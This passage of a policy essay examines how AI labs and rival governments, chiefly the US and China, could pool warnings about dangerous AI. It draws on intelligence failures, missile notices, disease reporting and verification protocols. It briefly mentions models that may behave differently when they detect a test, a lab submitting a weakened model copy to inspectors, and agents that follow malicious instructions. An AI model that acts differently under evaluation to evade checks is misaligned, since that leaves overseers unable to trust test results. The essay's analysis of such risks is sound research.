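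Both explanations fit the summer of 2001. The threat reports were numerous and alarming, but few gave a time, place or method, and most concerned targets overseas. Some officials, including the deputy defence secretary, also questioned whether the threats were real, and the head of the CIA had to insist that they were. On August 6 the president received a briefing on al-Qaeda's wish to attack inside the United States, the 36th item that year about the group or its leader and the first devoted to that possibility. The 9/11 Commission found that his security staff held no meeting in response. The Potomac collision fits Betts's explanation better, since the controllers had picked out the signal and named the place.

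Erik Dahl, a former naval intelligence officer, objects that these theories come from studying failures. In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013) he compares Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Navy codebreakers knew that Japan planned to attack a place it called "AF" and suspected it was Midway. They had the base there report, unencrypted, that it was short of fresh water, and soon intercepted a Japanese message reporting that AF was short of water. Admiral Nimitz, who trusted his codebreakers, sent his carriers to wait nearby, and they sank four Japanese carriers. Dahl concludes that warnings work when they are specific enough to act on and reach leaders willing to listen. His 2011 study of 176 failed terrorist plots against American targets supports this, as informants, tips and ordinary police work stopped many of them.

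Dahl's two conditions are useful for judging a pool of AI warning signs, although some of those plots might have collapsed on their own and it is easy to decide afterwards that a leader was receptive. Combining records can make a warning more specific, as it did when the analysts matched Mihdhar's name to his arrival in July. It does much less to make the recipient receptive. The request to find Mihdhar gave his name and last known city, but no senior FBI official discussed it.

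### What fifty false alarms cost

Leaders sometimes have good reason to discount warnings. In the earlier example, one report in 1,000 was real and analysts wrongly flagged 5% of the rest. Even if analysts caught every real report, each would come with about 50 false alarms, so any given alarm would have only about a 2% chance of being true.

Suppose that suspending a model for several days costs its developer $20 million and prevents $500 million of damage if the threat is real. Suspending the model after all 51 alarms would cost just over $1 billion to save $500 million, so the developer would do better to ignore every alarm. A suspension is worth its cost only if the chance that the threat is real is above 20/500, or 4%.

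The answer changes if an analyst can run a cheap second test. Suppose it costs $100,000, is independent of the first, and also flags 5% of harmless cases and catches 90% of real ones.

| Policy | Average number of suspensions | Total cost | Average damage prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore every alarm | 0 | $0 | $0 |
| Suspend after every alarm | 51 | $1,020 million | $500 million |
| Check first, then suspend | 3.4 | $73 million | $450 million |

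These amounts are invented, and the ranking depends on them. If the threat would do $2 billion of damage, suspending the model after every one of the 51 alarms would be worth it. For a pathogen that could kill thousands of people, a 2% chance may be enough to justify suspension. But a developer will probably demand stronger evidence than society would want, because it pays for its own suspensions while other people would suffer most of the damage.

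People also tire of false alarms. Suppose the real alarm is equally likely to come anywhere among the 51 alarms, and that staff stop taking alarms seriously after ten false ones in a row. They will act on the real one only if it is among the first ten, so there is an 80% chance they will ignore it. A stricter filter that flagged only 1% of harmless reports would cut the false alarms to about ten, but might miss a real threat that a looser one would catch.

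### Who could act on a warning about AI

A developer can respond fastest, because it can block a bypass within hours, close accounts, search its old test records or hold back a release. But the labs' published safety frameworks mostly cover what a lab will do when its own tests show that its model has crossed a threshold. Two older versions, Anthropic's of October 2024 and OpenAI's of April 2025, did discuss rivals. Each said that the company might relax its requirements if another developer went ahead with a dangerous system without comparable protection. OpenAI attached conditions, including that it would disclose the change publicly. Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 covered sending warnings. The company aimed to tell governments if one of its models posed a serious unmitigated risk, and might tell other organisations too. None of these versions appears to have required a lab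 to retest its models because a rival had found something alarming.

Under the European Union's code of practice, companies that sign are expected to reassess their safety frameworks when serious incidents or near misses involving their own models or "similar models" suggest that a risk has become unacceptable. A rival's near miss could therefore force a review if the company heard about it, but the review need not lead to a pause.

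Governments can compel a response to a warning, but the officials who understand the warning may lack that power. The NSA apparently lacked it in the cryptography episode.

Cloud providers are less obvious candidates to act on warnings, but they can cut off customers, and most labs and many people who misuse models rent computing power from them. In September 2025 Microsoft disabled some services for an Israeli military unit, seven weeks after *The Guardian* reported that the unit was using Microsoft's cloud to store intercepted Palestinian phone calls. Microsoft said that it had relied on its own business records and had not looked at the customer's content, so it would have struggled to discover this use without an outside warning. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) proposes that providers verify their largest customers, record how much computing they use and help enforce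 rules.

But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models that compete with some of their customers' models. If one of them cut off a rival lab because of a confidential warning, the lab could reasonably suspect a commercial motive.

### Deciding the response in advance

In 2001, American agencies responded much better to threats abroad than at home. Officials quickly closed the US embassy in Yemen after a threat against it, and the Navy moved ships out of port in Bahrain. A White House counterterrorism official told the 9/11 Commission that agencies working overseas had a "playbook" for such threats, whereas domestic agencies had none and nobody told them to write one. On July 5, officials responsible for immigration, aviation and customs attended a briefing on the threat but left believing they could not send warnings to their field offices. The immigration service's representative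 asked for a summary she could pass on but never received it.

The collision-avoidance system on the jet that crashed in Washington could give both kinds of warning. A "traffic advisory" alerts pilots to a nearby aircraft. A "resolution advisory" instructs them to climb or descend, and the airline trained its crews to obey it at once, even against a controller's instructions. The crew received a traffic advisory about 20 seconds before the collision, but they had learned not to manoeuvre on that alone. The system does not issue resolution advisories to a descending plane below 900 feet, partly because too many would be needless. When the NTSB simulated a newer system that could give instructions down to 300 feet, the risk of a near midair collision fell by more than 90%.

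Alaga and Schuett propose something similar for AI in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). A lab whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities would pause some of its work and notify the other labs, which would pause related work too. They would all resume only after studying the danger and adding adequate safeguards. The labs could do this voluntarily, sign an agreement, or hire the same auditor to run the scheme, or a law could require it. Competition law makes the private versions risky, and automatic pauses would give a lab that had fallen behind a stronger reason to exaggerate danger.

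Stock exchanges have used automatic pauses for decades, with mixed results. For most of the trading day, American exchanges halt all trading for 15 minutes if a leading share index falls 7%, and they did so four times in March 2020. China introduced a similar rule in January 2016, with thresholds of only 5% and 7%, and dropped it within a week. Many observers thought that investors had hurried to sell before the next halt. Labs might similarly try to avoid a pause by releasing a model just before a test that could trigger one, or by not running the test.

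Labs could reduce these problems by starting with responses that need few resources and are easy to reverse. They might agree on a scale like this one and estimate the probabilities from their combined evidence.

| Estimated chance that the threat is real | Agreed response |
|---|---|
| About 5% or more | Every lab searches its own records within three days and reports the result, even if it finds nothing |
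| Above 20% | Labs restrict the affected feature for a week while they run a second test |
| Above 50% | Labs tell the government, and each decides separately whether to suspend its model |

In the earlier example of three labs, the first lab's report would trigger only a search to check whether anyone else had seen the same thing. The thresholds should be lower for threats that could kill many people.

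The agreement would also need to specify who receives a warning and when that person must answer in writing. A lab could still decline to act, but it would have to give a reason that the others could challenge. The controllers at Reagan National spent more than a decade asking for Route 4 to be moved, and investigators found no written reply.

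## Whether hostile states can pool warnings

Two American labs that exchange warnings can sign a contract, ask a court to enforce it and lobby Congress for protection. Governments have no such authority above them. If China warned the United States about a dangerous AI system, American officials could not subpoena the lab to check whether the warning was true, and China could not stop them from using the warning to their own advantage. Even close allies sometimes stop sharing because of what the other side does.

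### What allies tell one another

The Five Eyes (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) share more intelligence than any other group of states. Their partnership grew out of a secret agreement of March 1946, in which American and British codebreakers promised to exchange nearly everything they learned from foreign communications, including raw intercepts and methods of decryption. Each side needed the other's consent to make an exception. Yet each country marks some material for its own nationals only.

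Disputes have interrupted intelligence sharing within the partnership. In 1985 the United States cut much of the intelligence it gave New Zealand after it turned away an American warship that might have carried nuclear weapons. After the 2017 Manchester bombing, British police briefly stopped passing evidence to the Americans because photographs of the scene had reached *The New York Times*. CNN reported in November 2025 that Britain had stopped supplying intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it considered the American strikes on them illegal. The US secretary of state called the report false. The partnership can still handle AI findings quickly. The Record reported that the United States briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency on the cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026, and the agency confirmed they were real.

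Government bodies that test AI models have a separate network, launched in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members were Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In December 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. China is not a member.

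The network's joint exercises have mostly dealt with how to test models. In the first, several institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which anyone could download, to see whether they got the same results. Later exercises tested how models behave in languages such as Farsi and Kiswahili, and whether AI agents would leak data, help with fraud or carry out cyberattacks. This work helps with pooling warnings because one institute can't interpret another's alarming score unless both measure in the same way.

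There is much less evidence that members exchange unpublished findings. The American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release in late 2024, but the network has not said that all its members see one another's confidential results. A lab that gives one institute early access to a model probably expects a say in who else hears about it, so something like originator control would apply here too.

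### Missile notices

Some adversaries have reliably warned each other about a narrow set of events for decades. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union opened Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres in Washington and Moscow, staffed around the clock. The centres send notices in fixed formats, which leave little room for mistranslation. At least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, each country tells the other the planned date, the launch area and the expected impact area.

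A country that announces a missile launch in advance reveals little, because the other country's satellites would detect the heat of the launch anyway. The notice still helps, because satellites are much worse at showing whether a launch is a test. New START, a 2010 treaty limiting nuclear weapons, required far more detail, such as notices when individual missiles moved. The United States and Russia exchanged more than 25,000 notices under it before Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

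Russia said in 2023 that it would keep announcing launches. According to the Kremlin, Russia warned Washington through the centres about half an hour before it fired a new type of missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro in November 2024. The notices that helped prevent an accidental nuclear war continued even after relations collapsed and the more revealing ones stopped.

A government can also receive a notice and fail to pass it on to the people who need it. Norway told Russia and other countries weeks in advance about a scientific rocket it launched in January 1995. The message never reached the Russian radar operators, who thought the rocket might be an American missile. President Yeltsin activated the briefcase from which he could order a nuclear strike.

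In 2013 the two countries extended the centres' work to cyber incidents. The Obama administration used them on October 31, 2016, to warn Russia about interference in the American election. Russia kept denying that it had interfered. The centres delivered the accusation but provided no shared facts for settling it.

The United States and China have no comparable agreement on missiles. But China gave Washington some advance notice before it fired an intercontinental missile into the Pacific in September 2024, which suggests it sees some value in the practice.

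### Satellites on a collision course

The US military tracks tens of thousands of objects in orbit and warns satellite operators, including China's, of possible collisions. The warnings once went to Beijing through diplomats, which was slow given that the objects travel at several kilometres a second. In 2014 American officials said they had begun arranging to send the warnings directly.

China and the United States quarrelled in 2021 despite the channel. China told the United Nations that its space station had twice had to dodge Starlink satellites, which belong to the American company SpaceX. The United States replied that neither approach had met its threshold for an emergency warning, and that it knew of no attempt by China to make contact. China's foreign ministry then said that its officials had sent several emails and received no answer. The two countries disagreed about what counted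 as dangerous, and China's emails apparently did not reach the right people.

In October 2025 a NASA official told a conference in Sydney that China's space agency had just contacted NASA about a possible collision for the first time, and had offered to move its own satellite. Until then, NASA had sent the messages and moved its own satellites. The contact took place despite a 2011 law that restricts NASA's dealings with China. Each country can measure the orbits itself, and debris from a collision would threaten both countries' satellites.

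### Shared sensors and disease reports

The nuclear test-ban treaty of 1996 has never come into force, but its monitoring system works. About 300 stations detect vibrations in the ground and sound in the sea and air, and sample the air for radioactive particles. They send their readings to Vienna, and every country that has signed the treaty can get the same raw data and analysis. The United States and China have signed the treaty but not ratified it. The treaty leaves governments to judge whether someone has tested a bomb, so staff in Vienna do not accuse anyone of doing so.

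A country can still switch off the stations on its own territory. In August 2019 an explosion at a Russian military site killed five nuclear specialists, and several Russian radiation stations soon stopped transmitting. Russia said sending the data was voluntary.

Some events are also too small to identify. In February 2026 the United States accused China of secretly testing a nuclear weapon in June 2020, which China denied. The head of the monitoring organisation said that a station in Kazakhstan had recorded two very small events 12 seconds apart, but that this data alone could not establish their cause. The shared sensors still narrowed the dispute to whether there had been a very small explosion.

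Disease reporting relies more on the honesty of the country where an outbreak starts. Under the International Health Regulations, as revised in 2005, a government considers four questions about an outbreak:

- Is its effect on public health serious?
- Is it unusual or unexpected?
- Is there a significant risk that it will spread abroad?
- Is there a significant risk that other countries will restrict travel or trade?

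If the answer to any two is yes, the government must tell the World Health Organization (WHO) within 24 hours. The last question is awkward because a country that answers yes will probably suffer for reporting.

Governments wrote these rules partly because China had waited until February 2003 to report SARS, a new lung disease that had appeared the previous November. The rules did not end the delays. On December 31, 2019, WHO staff learned of the first known COVID-19 cases from a notice on the website of Wuhan's health commission. The next day they asked China to confirm the cases, and they received a reply on January 3. Chinese laboratories had sequenced the virus's genome by then, but it was not made public until January 11, when a team in Shanghai released it without official permission. The authorities closed the team's laboratory the following day for "rectification".

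South Africa did much better in November 2021, when its scientists promptly reported the Omicron variant of the virus. Within days, dozens of countries had restricted travel from southern Africa. The South African government complained that this amounted to punishing the country for its skill at detecting new variants. An AI lab that lost its product after an honest report would have the same complaint.

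| Arrangement | What a country reveals | Can others check it? |
|---|---|---|
| Missile notices | Date, launch area and impact area | Yes, with satellites and radar |
| Collision warnings | An object's expected path, and some idea of how well the sender tracks it | Yes, with radar and telescopes |
| Test-ban monitoring | Readings from stations on its territory | Mostly, by comparing them with stations elsewhere |
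| Disease reports | Cases inside its borders | Poorly, until travellers carry the disease abroad |
| AI test results | What an unreleased model did | Rarely |

AI test results are most like disease reports. Reports of a break-in are easier to check because the victim has its own records, as Hugging Face did in July. Test results are also easier to check when anyone can download the model. American testers can examine many leading Chinese models without asking, but the strongest American models are mostly closed, so China has more unanswered questions about American models than the United States has about Chinese ones.

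### The US–China channel

*中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a commentary on the Chinese business site Huxiu, retells a CNN report that American forces came close to boarding a Chinese cargo ship in the spring of 2026 because of an AI error. A military intelligence analyst had used a chatbot, which wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying parts for nuclear weapons to Iran. Aircraft had taken off by the time a senior analyst reread the intelligence report and rejected it. The Pentagon declined to comment, and China's foreign ministry said it was not aware of the matter.

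CNN published the story on September 18. Two days later, Vice-Premier He Lifeng and the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, began trade talks in New York. According to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*, China's commerce ministry said the two men also held a first dialogue on AI as part of the talks. Officials from the two countries had already met once to discuss AI, in Geneva in May 2024. The Huxiu commentary suggests that the ship may have prompted the agreement that followed, but its evidence is the order of the dates, and neither government has linked the two.

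The United States and China reached an agreement on AI at the end of President Xi's state visit to Washington. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) announced a regular AI dialogue, with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Officials had discussed giving each other early warning of threats, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel*. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. American agencies had accused six Chinese companies of distillation earlier that month, but the dispute evidently did not stop the talks.

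Each government published its own version of the text, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. The American version refers to "SI incidents", for super intelligence, and the Chinese version to "AI incidents". Neither passage defines an incident, and that omission matters more than the difference in wording. If the two countries adopted California's definition, even the Hugging Face breach would not count as an incident.

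Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a post by an account linked to China's state broadcaster, proposes that China and the United States first agree which kinds of model behaviour count as a serious loss of control. They would then decide which incidents to report, how quickly and with what information, and what should happen if one side fails to report. The last part is ambitious, since neither the missile notices nor the disease rules carry a real penalty for failing to report. The post also argues that without reports there will be no record of cases from which to learn how the risks develop.

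The Huxiu commentary raises concerns about who decides that a threat is serious, and says that China will not accept a threshold set by one side. It also notes that China had not named the body that would answer the line. In mid-November, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* noted that neither the staffing nor the procedure after an alert was public.

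Getting an answer is a problem, because China has a history of leaving crisis lines unanswered. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart. China refused the call and later said that Washington had not created the right atmosphere for it. The missile centres avoid this problem because their staff constantly exchange routine notices, so a message does not need a minister's approval to get through. An AI channel could avoid it too if the countries used it every week to report minor faults.

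On November 10 Bessent said he also expected the countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). President Trump had said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) quotes Xi's call for closer coordination against AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control.

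In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent said the presidents had agreed that neither side should launch a major military operation without human involvement. The Xinhua account does not mention this agreement. In the same interview, Bessent called America's technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks.

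It is not clear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. In Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on November 24, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri still described it as due that month. He thinks incident notices are a good start but help only after something has gone wrong, so the talks should turn to what developers must do before releasing a powerful system. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

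China also wants a wider forum. Asked whether talks between two countries were enough, a foreign ministry spokesman said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN already has a scientific panel on AI, though the United States voted against its appointment in February 2026. But the panel assesses published research, so it is no substitute for a body that receives confidential warnings.

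### What Chinese rules would allow

Chinese companies must already follow strict rules for reporting cybersecurity incidents. Since November 2025, operators of critical infrastructure have had to report significant incidents within an hour, and most other network operators within four hours. New York's AI law will allow 72 hours. The Chinese rules are for cyber incidents in general, so they may not cover a test result suggesting that a model could help make a weapon.

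A Chinese rule from 2021 is a more serious obstacle. It requires companies to report flaws in their network products to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and forbids people to share unpublished flaws with foreign organisations other than the product's maker. In 2023 researchers writing for the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, found that the ministry shares these reports with a body run by China's main civilian intelligence agency. An American lab that told a Chinese lab about a flaw in its software would therefore have to assume Chinese intelligence might read the message. A Chinese lab would have a similar worry about American labs, which brief the NSA.

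Chinese institutions have written safety frameworks that resemble Western ones. In September 2025 a national standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework, which covers loss of control and help with weapons. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, published a framework with "yellow lines" for early warning and "red lines" that a model must not cross. The laboratory then tested recent models in seven areas, including cyberattacks, biology and self-replication, and reported that none had crossed a red line. Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, signed voluntary safety commitments in December 2024. These documents give the two countries some common vocabulary but do not oblige a lab to warn anyone abroad.

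Much of that vocabulary comes from unofficial meetings. The International Dialogues on AI Safety have brought together leading Chinese and Western scientists since 2023. In Beijing in March 2024, participants proposed red lines, including ones on self-replication, weapons and deception. In Venice that September, they called for agreements under which national authorities would report incidents to one another and plan jointly for emergencies. The Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a separate dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. Such groups can test an idea without committing a government, but they have no secret warnings to exchange. Kyle Chan of Brookings argues that official talks matter because they show Chinese participants that their leaders approve, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026).

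### Boasts, tricks and target lists

A government might reasonably distrust a warning from its main rival. If a state reports that its own model can break into power stations, the report is both a safety warning and a threat. A warning about the rival's models can also look self-serving. In September 2025, the US testing centre reported that agents built on one of DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times more likely than leading American models to follow malicious instructions. The same evaluation reported that DeepSeek's models lagged in performance and cost more to run than a comparable American one, so a Chinese engineer could easily have taken the warning for advertising.

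The models discussed earlier suggest that news of a rival's progress can also speed up a race, particularly between close competitors. China Daily reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese AI models only about 3% behind their American rivals on benchmark scores.

Warnings can also be deliberately false. During the Cold War, the FBI used double agents to persuade the Soviet Union that the United States had secretly kept its biological weapons programme after renouncing it in 1969. Raymond Garthoff, a former American diplomat, later argued that this deception may have encouraged the Soviet Union to expand its own programme. A state could also invent a hazard to slow its rival, as could a lab that has fallen behind.

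An honest incident report may also help an attacker. If the United States told China that a rogue agent had entered a water company's network, China would learn that the network was vulnerable and that the defenders had noticed. The sender can leave out the victim's name and wait to report until the flaw is fixed. *The U.S. and China Plan to Establish a Communication Channel* (Easy Mandarin News, 2026), a simplified report for language learners, relays experts' view that each side could explain an incident's cause, effects and handling without revealing companies' technology. That would be enough for the channel's most urgent use, stopping one country from mistaking the other's accident for an attack.

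### Warnings a rival can check

Suppose American officials think there is a 10% chance that a certain training method makes models dangerous, and China warns them that it does. An honest sender would give such a warning 80% of the time if the danger were real and 4% of the time if it were not, so the warning would raise the probability to 69%. But if there were a 30% chance that China was playing a trick and would send the warning 80% of the time whether or not the danger were real, the probability would rise only to 25%.

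But the warning may also explain how to test for the danger. If an American lab runs the test on its own model, and the test is as accurate as an honest sender, a positive result raises the probability from 25% to 87%. A negative result lowers it to about 6%. The Americans no longer have to trust China very much, because they use the warning only to decide where to look. This assumes that the lab understands the test well enough to know that it measures what China says it measures.

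Experts at a Brookings event in October favoured modest exchanges of this kind. China Daily reports that Chan suggested "selective sharing", in which the two sides would start with a little information about worrying incidents, some of it already public, and gradually add more. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment wanted engineers to compare how they build test environments that can contain a model, and how they test models that may behave differently when they notice a test. James Lewis, who has negotiated with China, thought it too early for arms control, partly because the necessary data does not exist. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) similarly favours work on shared protocols and verification methods, on the grounds that it is less likely to spread dangerous abilities or sensitive information.

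Some facts about a rival's AI will never be checkable this way, so researchers have looked for ways to prove them without exposing the model. Yonadav Shavit proposed one in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023). Specialised chips would occasionally save a fingerprint of the model they were training. Inspectors would collect fingerprints from a sample of chips, and the developer would have to produce a training record that explained them. The inspectors could confirm that the record was genuine by rerunning short stretches of the training on computers that both sides trust. This would show how a model was trained and how much computing it took, but not how dangerous it had become.

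Physicists have solved a similar problem for nuclear warheads, at least in principle. *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (Glaser, Barak and Goldston, 2014) describes how an inspector could confirm that a warhead is genuine without learning its design. The inspector fires neutrons through the warhead at a set of detectors. Suppose a genuine warhead lets through 40, 70 and 20 neutrons at three detectors. Those numbers would reveal something about the design, so the owner secretly loads the detectors beforehand with counts of 60, 30 and 80. A genuine warhead then brings every detector to 100, so the inspector learns only that it matches. A fake that lets through 40, 50 and 20 gives totals of 100, 80 and 100.

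The owner might cheat by loading the detectors to suit a fake warhead. To prevent this, the owner prepares two sets of detectors, and the inspector chooses at random which to use on the suspect warhead and which on one known to be genuine. If the sets differ, the inspector has a 50% chance of catching the owner in each round, and a 97% chance over five rounds. A team at Princeton later demonstrated the idea with arrangements of metal cubes.

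An AI version might use the cryptographic tools described earlier to run an agreed test on a hidden model and release only the score. The inspector would still need to know that the lab had submitted the right model. A warhead taken from a deployed missile is almost certainly real, whereas a lab can copy a model in minutes, weaken the copy and submit that. The model might also detect the test and behave well during it. For now, two hostile governments could much more easily exchange descriptions of faults that each can look for in its own systems, such as a setting that leaves a test environment open to the internet.
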